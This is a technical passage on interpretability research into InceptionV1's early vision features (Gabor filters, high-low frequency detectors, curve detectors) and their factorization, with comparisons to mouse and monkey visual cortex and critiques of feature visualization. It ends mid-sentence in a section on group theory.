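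The theorem's main limitation, which Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge, is that it leaves out the envelope. A Gabor filter is a local, imperfect version of a harmonic, and the theorem covers only perfect ones. It also assumes complex weights, while InceptionV1 and nearly all other networks use real ones. It further assumes a technical condition that ordinary deep networks meet only in part. Finally, it doesn't determine which frequencies a network should learn, since every value of $k$ satisfies the equation.

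Convolution and a final average already make a convolutional network nearly invariant to shifts, whatever its filters look like. Learning waves would not help with this, so shift invariance alone is unlikely to explain the Gabor filters in InceptionV1. It is a more natural explanation for waves in a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel and no built-in symmetry.

Olah and colleagues note that fully connected networks trained on images learn Gabor filters repeatedly, at different positions, orientations and scales. Convolution makes the copies at different positions unnecessary, but the first layer of a convolutional network still contains versions of the same filter that differ in orientation and scale. In 2011 James Bergstra and colleagues built this repetition into a sparse coding model by shifting, rotating and resizing a single Gabor filter to produce all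 the others.

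## High-low frequency detectors

A Gabor filter measures how strongly one spatial frequency is present at one place in the image. Three layers later, in 3a, InceptionV1 has neurons that compare the frequencies at two neighbouring places. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues found fifteen of them among the layer's 256 neurons and described them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. All fifteen respond to fine texture beside coarse or smooth texture, and they differ mainly in which direction the fine texture lies.

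The team had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors, which Chris Olah first noticed, because they had no hints like those for curve detectors. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build curves from short edges and why curves would help it recognize objects. The discovery was useful to the Circuits project because one worry about reverse-engineering networks was that people would only understand features they could have guessed beforehand.

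### Edges, boundaries and changes of frequency

An edge detector responds to a change in brightness across a line. It fires where a white wall meets a grey one, but a high-low frequency detector responds little there because both walls are smooth.

In a close-up photograph of a hummingbird, the tiny feathers on the bird's head are sharp and the background is blurred. Blurring removes high spatial frequencies and leaves the low ones, so the frequency changes at the bird's outline even where the feathers and background are equally bright. Photographers call this blur bokeh, and it is a clue to depth because objects at different distances from the camera are rarely all in focus.

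Boundary detectors, which appear one layer later in 3b, respond where one object ends and another begins, whether the boundary is marked by an edge, a change of colour or a change of texture. Boundaries and frequency changes often coincide, but either can occur alone. One of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 3a:136 shows an MP3 player, where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on the same object. Watermark text also strongly activated the neuron. Conversely, a plain mug in front of a plain wall has a clear boundary but hardly any change in frequency.

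### Three tests

Schubert and colleagues began with feature visualization. The optimized images for all the detectors had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For 3a:136, they also optimized a batch of images together, with an added term that rewards differences among them. If the neuron also responded strongly to something unrelated, some of the images should have shown it. The images varied, but they all kept the contrast in frequency. Other patterns formed along the boundary, and the researchers thought these probably lay outside the area that has much effect on the neuron.

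The high-frequency side of these images is always green and magenta. The researchers traced these colours to the preceding layer, where some neurons that respond to fine texture, such as conv2d2:123, also respond slightly to bright greens and magentas.

For the second test, they collected the crops of ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated 3a:136. Many showed a sharp, highly textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. All had an area of high frequency beside an area of low frequency.

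The third test used synthetic images, each with a finely patterned half and a coarsely patterned half. The researchers varied the orientation of the whole image and the ratio between the two frequencies, and plotted every neuron's response to each combination. They varied the ratio partly as a check, because an orientation preference that appeared at only one ratio might be an artifact of the stimulus. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full 360 degrees. The range is 360 degrees rather than 180 because rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides.

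The tests partly make up for one another's limitations. The photographs were only those that activated 3a:136 most strongly, so they give no information about what activates it weakly. The synthetic images all contained a frequency change, so they show which orientation a neuron responds to but can't show that it doesn't respond to other kinds of image. The varied visualizations give some evidence on that, though a few images can't rule out every alternative. The best supplement is the network's weights, which show how the neurons' responses are produced.

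### Measuring fineness

If a fine texture and a coarse one have the same average brightness, a filter that only adds up weighted pixels can't distinguish them by its average output. Averaged over all positions on a large texture, the filter's output equals the sum of its weights times the texture's average brightness.

ReLU avoids this problem by discarding negative outputs. The 8-pixel Gabor filter in the earlier example had a peak response of 50.3. As a matching grating moves past, the filter's response averages zero, but after ReLU the average is $50.3/\pi$, or 16.0. For a grating of equal contrast with stripes four times as wide, the average after ReLU is only 1.0. Adding up the rectified outputs of many small filters at different positions and orientations therefore gives a rough measure of how much fine texture a region contains. Larger filters can do the same for coarse texture.

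A network could get from there to a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could take neurons that measure fineness regardless of orientation and give them opposite weights on the two sides of a line. Or it could first form small detectors that respond to a texture contrast in one direction, then add up several of them along the line. In the first design, the weights from a given input neuron should be positive on one side and negative on the other. In the second, the weights from a suitable input neuron should form a positive stripe down the middle.

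The weights mostly match the first design. For 3a:110, most of the strong weights from conv2d2 belong to one of two sets of neurons. One set excites on the left and inhibits on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors use the same two sets, with the excitatory and inhibitory areas rotated. One set responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones.

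Neuron 181 of conv2d2 also fits this pattern, although it responds to a contrast between textures and so would suit the second design. Its weights to 3a:70 resemble those of the fine-texture neurons and do not form a stripe, perhaps because neuron 181 responds more strongly to high frequencies.

### The two frequency factors

To check that the two sets were real, Schubert and colleagues factorized the weights. Factorization approximates a large table of numbers by multiplying smaller ones together. Let $W_d(u,n)$ be the weight from neuron $n$ of the earlier layer, at position $u$ in the filter, to detector $d$. The approximation is

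$$W_d(u,n)\approx S_d^{\mathrm{HF}}(u)\,C^{\mathrm{HF}}(n)+S_d^{\mathrm{LF}}(u)\,C^{\mathrm{LF}}(n).$$

All the detectors share two lists, the high-frequency factor $C^{\mathrm{HF}}$ and the low-frequency factor $C^{\mathrm{LF}}$, which give the contribution of each earlier neuron. Each detector $d$ has its own spatial maps $S_d$, which give the sign and strength of each factor at each position. For a 3 by 3 filter over the 192 neurons of conv2d2, the method replaces a detector's 1,728 weights with 18 numbers of its own and two shared lists of 192.

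The method is called non-negative matrix factorization because it normally allows no negative numbers. Here the researchers applied that rule only to the lists $C$ and let the spatial maps take either sign. The rule matters because the two spatial maps turn out to be nearly mirror images in sign, so that $S_d^{\mathrm{LF}}\approx-S_d^{\mathrm{HF}}$. The formula then collapses to

$$W_d(u,n)\approx S_d^{\mathrm{HF}}(u)\,\big(C^{\mathrm{HF}}(n)-C^{\mathrm{LF}}(n)\big),$$

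and a method free to use negative numbers could describe the weights with a single pattern, "fine minus coarse". Forbidding negative entries in $C$ keeps the two sets of neurons apart.

Asking for two factors always produces two, so the researchers needed separate evidence that the factors correspond to frequency. They ran feature visualization on each weighted combination of neurons, which produced a generic fine pattern for one and a generic coarse pattern for the other. They then made synthetic images that each contained a single frequency, with wavelengths from the full width of the input down to a tenth of it, and rotated each image through a range of angles. Both factors responded to frequency and were mostly insensitive to orientation. Averaged over the angles, the high-frequency factor responded to short wavelengths and the low-frequency factor to long ones.

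Neither factor depends on a single neuron. The five largest coefficients for conv2d2 range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency factor. Factorizing the connections to conv2d1, one layer further back, gave a similar pair of factors.

### A worked example

In each column of weights the researchers noticed a pattern close to 1, 2, 1. The Sobel filter, a hand-designed edge detector from image processing, has the same structure:

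$$S^{\mathrm{HF}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{\mathrm{LF}}=-S^{\mathrm{HF}}.$$

Suppose a detector has these spatial maps and no bias. Let each factor output 1 where its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere, and let their contributions cancel at positions on the dividing line. The detector adds up the contributions from the nine positions as follows.

| Texture in the receptive field | Sum | After ReLU |
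|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 8 | 8 |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees | 6 | 6 |
| The same, turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on the left, fine on the right | −8 | 0 |
| Fine on the left, blank on the right | 4 | 4 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, fine texture on the left contributes $1+2+1=4$ through the high-frequency map, and coarse texture on the right contributes another 4 through the low-frequency map. A uniform texture gives zero because its left and right contributions cancel. Orientation tuning is broad, but a negative bias would narrow it. With a bias of −4, the first three rows would give 4, 2 and 0. The detector is in effect an edge detector applied to a map of texture fineness instead of brightness.

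### How far to trust the factorization

The factorization treats the network as linear, although the intermediate neurons between conv2d2 and the detectors in 3a have a ReLU and pass nothing on when they are inactive. The researchers removed such nonlinear steps, multiplied the remaining weights together and handled positive and negative influences separately. They acknowledged that this is not a good approximation of how the network behaves. The factorization estimates how an earlier neuron would affect the detector if the neurons between them were active. The estimate is rougher for conv2d1, where the path to the detectors includes an extra layer.

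InceptionV1's design might also make the factors look tidier than they are. The detectors that the article identifies by number, such as 3a:70 and 3a:136, belong to the layer's 3×3 branch, where a 1×1 convolution called a bottleneck first mixes the 192 channels of conv2d2 into a smaller number. So the weights in the analysis are already the product of shared mixtures and spatial maps, the same form as the factorization. But the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues gave it 96 channels, which leaves room for far more than two factors. The researchers also found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

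The article gives no figure for how much of the weights the two factors reproduce. The factors are therefore better evidence for the general plan of the circuit, with fine texture on one side and coarse on the other, than for an exact account of any single neuron.

### What the next layer does with them

To find out what the detectors are for, Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in 3b by the square root of the sum of their squared weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect some kind of boundary. The detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, lines, curves and textures. One example is 3b:365, which responds to an hourglass shape.

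Neuron 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries. It is excited by edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors that are arranged along a vertical line and respond to vertical transitions. It receives about the same excitation whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. The three other boundary neurons that the article examines, 3b:151, 3b:368 and 3b:376, also have similar weights for the two detectors in each opposite pair.

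This makes sense for a boundary detector, because an object can be sharper or blurrier than its background. As with a pair of opposite Gabor filters, adding the outputs of two opposite detectors with equal weights gives the size of the frequency change without its direction.

High-low frequency detectors also strongly inhibit neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, through negative weights at places and angles where the object should continue without a break. A frequency change there is evidence against the shape.

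Olah's group thought boundary detection was the likely reason that training produces these neurons, since training only builds an early feature if later layers can use it. Their evidence for this role comes from inspecting the network's weights. The article doesn't report a stronger test, which would be to switch off the fifteen neurons and measure how much worse the boundary detectors work. The group also noted four larger versions of the neurons in mixed4a, the layer after 3b.

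According to later work by Gorton, 3b:376, one of the four boundary neurons, responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. A sparse autoencoder appears to split the neuron into two features at the same orientation, a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. The preference for fur may come from inputs other than the high-low frequency detectors.

### Other networks

The same article reports similar neurons in three other image classifiers, at nearly the same relative depth.

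| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Depth here means the layer's index divided by the number of layers. All the matches are single neurons, not combinations of neurons chosen to imitate InceptionV1. The exact orientations vary, but Schubert and colleagues report that each network has a family covering the full 360 degrees. They repeated the factorization on AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and each time got one fine and one coarse factor with nearly opposite spatial maps. AlexNet is the most useful check of the three because its second layer takes input directly from its first.

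The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight trained layers and choosing an adjacent layer would change its figure by at least 12 percentage points. The researchers also paired each neuron with its closest counterpart in InceptionV1. This shows that similar neurons exist, but not how often such a search would fail. All but one of these networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The exception is a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, in which the researchers found candidates for three directions. They expected most practical datasets to produce the feature but allowed that an artificial one might not.

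All of these networks date from 2012 to 2016, and researchers have tested newer ones for other features. Longon (2025) writes in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* that architectures other than InceptionV1 remain largely unexplored. That study mentions high-low frequency detectors only as earlier work and examines features that recur at different scales.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of modern networks. Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from three vision transformers, then labelled 6,600 of them by hand, 200 for each layer. They found edges, curves and low-frequency textures, and they repeated the tuning-curve test for curve detectors, but not the one for frequency transitions. Their results suggest why early layers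 of a transformer might handle such transitions differently. One first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the grid of patches, but misses it when it is split between patches. A patch in that model is 16 pixels wide, while the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 have receptive fields 43 pixels wide. A frequency change in the middle of a patch would leave only 8 pixels on each side, too few for a coarse pattern, so a transformer would probably need to combine several patches to detect the change.

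Later studies that returned to InceptionV1 with better tools did not focus on high-low frequency detectors. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the branch of 3a that contains them, but concentrated on curve detectors. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) cites them as a family that recurs at many orientations, but analyses only 3b. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun, 2026) also revisits the curve detectors. These studies therefore neither replicate nor refute the 2021 findings. It remains open whether the family has more members hidden in superposition, as the curve detectors did.

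### Similar neurons in mice

The closest thing to independent support is a study of mouse visual cortex. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for images that differ as much as possible from one another but all excite the same neuron. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in V1, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used this model to generate one best image and 20 varied ones, each predicted to produce at least 85% of the best image's response. The next day they showed the generated images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

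For many neurons, the varied images had two parts. One part hardly changed from image to image. The other looked like different crops of one texture, so the neuron evidently responded to that texture wherever the crop was taken from. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built images with a fixed pattern in one part and random crops of texture in the other. In the living animals, these images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely of texture crops produced only 31%.

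Ding and colleagues compared the median spatial frequency of the two parts in 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. It was higher in the texture part in about 77% of the neurons and higher in the fixed part in about 5%. They write that this property "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

To test boundaries directly, they also took bird photographs with hand-traced outlines, replaced the bird and the background with gratings, and searched for the crop with the strongest predicted response for each neuron. For 99.1% of the neurons, this crop contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single grating with no boundary. However, the neurons' responses were all model predictions. The mice never saw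 the bird-shaped gratings, and the model was trained on ordinary photographs, which look quite different.

The resemblance, then, is that many neurons in mouse V1 have a high-frequency part next to a low-frequency part, and that they probably respond well to boundaries between the two. Beyond that the differences are considerable:

- More than a fifth of the mouse neurons responded best to a boundary where only the orientation changes, which an ideal high-low frequency detector would not register.
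- The influence of frequency on natural image patches was weak. The median correlation with the predicted response was 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part.
- The two halves of a mouse neuron work differently, since one tolerates shifts and the other needs a particular pattern. In InceptionV1 both factors respond to a general range of frequencies.
- The halves are also unequal in strength. Blanking out the fixed part of the best image left 74% of the response in the living animals, while blanking out the texture part left 33%. The two factors in InceptionV1 have nearly equal and opposite weights.

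The function of the mouse neurons is also uncertain. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023) reports that mice could not pick out a figure from its background in a way that generalized across textures. Recordings from V1 and two other visual areas showed no signal marking the figure independently of its texture. This doesn't contradict the findings of Ding and colleagues, whose neurons are partly selective for particular textures. Replacing a neuron's own texture with one that suited a different neuron reduced its response to 74%. Such neurons could mark the boundaries of some textures and miss those of others. A high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 should be less selective, because its inputs depend much more on how fine a texture is than on which texture it is.

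## Curve detectors and the evidence that they are rotated copies

A curve detector is a neuron that responds to an arc bulging in a particular direction. InceptionV1 has ten of them in 3b, one layer after the high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues report that the ten respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They exclude neurons that detect circles, spirals or S-shapes, which combine several curves, and neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners.

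Nick Cammarata and other members of the Circuits project studied the ten neurons in detail in 2020. At the time, some researchers took it for granted that single neurons respond to meaningful properties of an image, while others suspected that their colleagues had misread the earlier examples. Curves were a useful test case because nearly everyone accepted that networks learn edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is shallow enough to trace a neuron's inputs back to the pixels.

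### Four claims about ten neurons

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, so the team separated it into four claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the neuron fire, not something that often accompanies them | Feature visualization; tracing responses to photographs back through the weights |
| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many radii, colours, brightnesses and textures | Drawn curves |
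| Purity | The neuron has no second, unrelated function | Photographs from every level of activation, some of them sorted by hand |
| Family | The neurons respond to rotated versions of one curve and together cover all orientations | Rotated photographs; drawn curves |

For causality, the team first used feature visualization. The optimized images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded differences among them.

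They then looked for the part of a photograph that made a neuron fire. Before ReLU, the response of a 3b neuron is roughly a weighted sum of the activations in 3a, though a bottleneck with its own ReLU lies between the two layers and makes this inexact. Multiplying each 3a activation by its weight gives its contribution to the sum. The team generated an image that excites the 3a neurons in proportion to the size of their contributions, which brings out the lines and curves in the photograph that affected the response most. The image can show whether a photograph of a clock excites a neuron because of the clock or because of its round rim.

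### Sorting photographs by hand

The evidence for purity comes mostly from one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work was manual. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, and higher activations are exponentially rarer than lower ones. The team sampled images at random across activation levels, including the negative values that ReLU discards. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the neuron's optimized image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

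Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images, without seeing their activations, into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit interval of activation. The categories separated cleanly by activation, but some images labelled unrelated also made the neuron fire. When the team traced these responses back, they found faint curves in many of the images. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves produces afterimages.

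The team concluded that 3b:379 is better than a person at detecting curves in these cases. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the tracing method draws pictures with 3a neurons, many of which respond to lines and small curves. The method would therefore tend to produce curved lines whether or not a person would find a curve in the photograph.

Sampling equally from each interval also hides how rare strong activations are. In the full dataset, most of the images labelled "curve" activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Labelling errors can explain at least part of this. Out of 1,000 images, about 890 don't activate the neuron, and mislabelling 2% of those would add about 18 false curves, possibly more than the number of images that activate it strongly.

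The team therefore also weighted each image by its activation. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$, the share of its expected activation that comes from a category $C$ is

$$\text{share}(C)=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}a(x)}{\sum_{x}a(x)}.$$

Curves and imperfect curves together supply 55% of the expected activation of neuron 3b:379. A small share of images can supply that much if the neuron responds to them strongly. For example, if a neuron fires for 10 of 100 images, nine times with an activation of 10 and once with an activation of 110, the strongest response comes from 1% of the images but supplies 110/200, or 55%, of the total activation.

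The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Both explanations are plausible, but 45% of the activation still has no label confirming the neuron's supposed function. The neuron is unlikely to have a common second function, because hundreds of images sampled across the whole range should have revealed one. Olah and colleagues accept that a rare second function remains possible.

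### Rotating the photographs

If two neurons are rotated copies of each other, rotating a photograph by the angle between them should make the second neuron respond as the first did to the original. The team tested this by rotating photographs that excite one curve detector and recording the responses of the whole family. They plotted the results as a joint tuning curve, which shows how several neurons respond to the same change in the stimulus. Each neuron's response is bell-shaped and peaks at its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response falls, the next one's rises.

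As with the high-low frequency detectors, the plot covers 360 degrees, because half a turn makes an arc bulge the other way.

This test is the most direct evidence for the family claim. Rotation preserves a photograph's objects, colours and textures, so if one neuron responded to clock rims and its neighbour to something unrelated, rotating a clock would deactivate the first without activating the second. The test can't show that the copies are exact, because two neurons could have similarly shaped bumps and still respond differently to colour or to perpendicular lines.

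### Drawing the curves

The team also drew curves with known radii and orientations, an approach borrowed from neuroscientists who had looked for curve-detecting cells in animals. The most effective of these simple drawings drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Changing the colour, or filling the shape instead of only outlining it, made little difference.

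The team plotted each neuron's response with orientation along the horizontal axis and radius along the vertical axis. The region of strong response is a triangle, wide for tight curves and narrow for flat ones. The reason is that a tighter curve contains more orientations. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through an angle of

$$\Delta=\frac{L}{r}\ \text{radians}.$$

An arc 60 pixels long turns through 115 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, 57 degrees if it is 60 and 29 degrees if it is 120. A straight line doesn't turn, and a full circle contains every orientation. A simplified neuron might fire whenever some part of the arc is within 20 degrees of its preferred orientation. The tightest of these arcs could rotate through 155 degrees without silencing that neuron, the flattest through 69 degrees and a straight line through 40.

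Real curve detectors also respond weakly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might respond to any shape with a suitably oriented edge. To check, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. The strong responses formed two bands, one for each side of the angle. They were strongest where the bands met, because there the whole angle most resembled the preferred curve. The team then rounded the corner in steps. The peak response rose at each step, and the space between the bands filled in to form the triangle. The neurons therefore respond partially to pieces of a curve, but much more to the smooth arc.

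### Findings that complicate the picture

The triangles have ragged edges because, in places, a barely visible change in orientation or radius changes the activation by several standard deviations. The Gabor neurons in conv2d1 are fragile in the same way, so the curve detectors may partly inherit this from them. The drawings varied only in orientation and radius, and the team expected that changing pixels freely would reveal worse cases. A smooth bump on a tuning curve therefore shows how a neuron generally responds, but its response to a particular image can be very different.

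Curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this combing and offered several explanations without choosing between them:

- Many real curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- Combing might help later layers to detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines might increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings.
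- It might be a side effect of how the network distinguishes a single line from a repeating texture.

Combing also appears in line detectors and in networks trained on other photographs. Whatever causes combing, "curve" does not fully describe what these neurons respond to.

InceptionV1 has small curve detectors in conv2d2 and larger ones in 3a. Both kinds also respond weakly to a curve rotated by 180 degrees, and the team called these weaker responses echoes. They probably occur because the middle of an arc runs in the same direction whichever way the arc bulges, so a detector that relies heavily on line detectors would respond somewhat to both curves. The ten neurons in 3b have no echoes. One layer later, in mixed4a, curve detectors begin to specialize in particular objects. For example, photographs show that neuron 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle. Without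 the photographs, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles.

The ten neurons don't cover the circle evenly, which is the most serious complication for the family claim. Even spacing would place them 36 degrees apart, but when the team plotted their responses to drawn curves around a circle, it found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons in 3b partly fill these gaps. The team called them double curve detectors because each responds to curves at two different orientations. Such a neuron can't be a rotated copy of one with a single preferred orientation, because rotation changes that orientation without adding a second. Gorton later found sparse autoencoder features that fill several of the gaps, and others that split a double curve detector into single curves. But the 2020 claim that curve neurons span all orientations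 was only approximately true of the neurons themselves.

### Writing the network by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also tested their understanding by trying to build curve detectors themselves. Olah made the first version, and Cammarata extended it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes the general method as starting with a network whose weights are all zero and writing them in by hand. In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he says a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers.

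The program builds curve detectors in stages, with Gabor filters feeding neurons for rough lines, which feed neurons for lines and small curves, which feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron receives positive weights from simpler neurons whose preferred direction matches the shape's direction at that point. For example, a neuron for a large arc is excited by small curve detectors along the arc, each at the angle the arc has there. The program can rotate one pattern of weights to fill in a whole family, which is how such a short program can produce a circuit with about 50,000 parameters.

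Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then showed the same drawn curves to the learned neurons and the hand-written ones, which responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible account of the learned weights would be, because leaving out a necessary step would stop the hand-written curve detectors from working, but could go unnoticed in such an account.

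The test shows that the proposed mechanism can produce responses like these, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that mechanism, since different weights can give similar responses to the same drawings. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many small weights in the learned circuit. Some of those weights may matter for natural photographs, since the artificial neurons tolerate changes in colour and texture less well than the learned ones.

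A more demanding test is to replace part of the original network with the hand-written version that imitates it. Olah says in the 80,000 Hours interview that this is possible. The resulting loss in classification accuracy would be the most informative measurement, because it would show whether later layers depend on anything the hand-written version lacks.

### Whether feature visualizations can mislead

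Much of the Circuits work relies on feature visualization, a method that later research gives reasons to distrust. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that the optimized images for its last layer were completely wrong, while the network still classified photographs almost as before. For example, an altered unit might respond to feathers in photographs while its optimized image shows a doughnut.

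The trick adds a small classifier that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from images produced by optimization. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the doughnut unit's signal by pushing it below zero, where ReLU removes it. When the input comes from optimization, it blocks the feather unit's signal instead. Altering the entire last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 network produce nearly identical images without losing accuracy.

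Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, the network that Cammarata's team studied. They generated images to activate its output units, each of which stands for one category, and compared the resulting activations with those from photographs. They scaled the similarity score so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same category and 0 is typical of two from different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations from an image optimized for a cat category are about as similar to those from a cat photograph as the activations from a pizza photograph are.

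This result doesn't transfer directly to curve detectors. An image optimized for an output unit can activate the right category through an unusual path across many layers, but only a few layers lie between the pixels and 3b. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a useful visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features.

The mathematical argument by Geirhos and colleagues applies to neurons at any depth. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know only exactly which images produce the highest and lowest values. Many different functions fit those facts, and they can give different values for every other image. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, and no other method can guarantee a smaller one. They prove this for general neural networks and for several narrower classes of function. They recommend using feature visualization with other methods,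 and using it to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis.

Olah takes a similar view in the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, comparing the images to variable names in a computer program because they suggest what a neuron does without proving it.

The curve experiments depend on feature visualization to different degrees:

| Experiment | Relies on optimized images? |
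|---|---|
| Optimized images of curves | Entirely |
| Tracing a response back to part of a photograph | Partly: the contributions are calculated from the weights, but the picture of them is optimized |
| Sampling and sorting photographs | No, except where tracing was used to reinterpret the labels |
| Rotating photographs | No |
| Drawing curves and angles | No |
| Comparing hand-written and learned neurons | No, although optimized images helped the researchers to understand the circuit |

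The drawn curves also support the causal claim without the optimized images, because the researchers varied each curve's orientation and radius and measured how the neurons responded. But the drawings have a related weakness, because an image that drives a neuron 24 standard deviations above average is very unlike most photographs, and the network might process it differently. The rotated photographs are closer to the training images, so it matters that they also show different neurons responding in turn as the orientation changes. Selected photographs can also mislead, since Geirhos and colleagues cite work that manipulates those too.

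### Curvature tuning in the monkey brain

Many cells in V4, an area midway through the primate visual system, are selective for curvature. Pospisil and colleagues compared recordings from macaque V4 with AlexNet. Their 362 stimuli were 51 simple closed shapes from an earlier study of V4, each shown at up to eight rotations.

They described each cell or unit with a model that multiplies two bell curves:

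$$R(c,\alpha)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{(\alpha-\mu_\alpha)^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2}\Big).$$

Here $c$ is the curvature of a piece of the shape's boundary, from concave to sharply convex, and $\alpha$ is the direction of that piece from the shape's centre. The cell's preferred values are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_\alpha$, and the two $\sigma$ values set how selective it is. For example, a cell might respond to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left.

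The model fitted many AlexNet units about as well as it fitted V4 cells. After a correction for noise in the recordings, it fitted the typical V4 cell somewhat better than the typical unit in any AlexNet layer. The fits were poorer in an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights, where only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model and none reached the highest values found in the trained network or in V4.

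However, a unit could fit these shapes well without being a curve detector. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 with a model that responds most to a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues found that the photographs that excited the unit most contained lines at one particular angle. The pointed shapes had excited it because their long edges ran in that direction. Its shape preferences also depended heavily on position. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit kept 87% of its overall response, but the ranking of the shapes by response became almost unrelated to the original one. Shape preferences in V4 are much more stable when shapes move, and only AlexNet's four deepest layers typically matched that stability.

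Many of the best-fitting units in the third to fifth convolutional layers responded to parts of object boundaries in photographs, such as the rounded lower edge of a dog's paw. The study therefore supports the idea that training on photographs produces curvature tuning similar to the brain's. It is weaker evidence about the ten neurons in 3b, which belong to a different network, and it didn't test whether the AlexNet units form families of rotated copies.

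The V4 model also distinguishes convex edges from concave ones, because it measures curvature relative to the object. For example, an arc that bulges to the left can be the convex left side of one object or the edge of a hollow in the right side of another. A curve detector in 3b should respond to both, since its response depends little on which side of the curve is filled.

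## Describing a feature family by one template and a group

Calling curve detectors rotated copies of one another describes how a whole set of neurons responds when the image rotates. We can make this description exact with group theory, using a template, which is one member of the family, and a group of transformations that produces the other members from it.

### Rotating the image and permuting the neurons

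Imagine four curve detectors whose preferred arcs bulge to the right, upward, to the left and downward. A photograph contains an arc that bulges to the right, and the neurons respond with 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the arc bulges upward. The second neuron now gives 0.9, its two neighbours give 0.3 and the opposite one gives 0, so the list reads 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0. These are the old numbers moved one place along, with the last one moved to the front. Multiplying by a suitable matrix, $P_r$, does the same to any list of four numbers:

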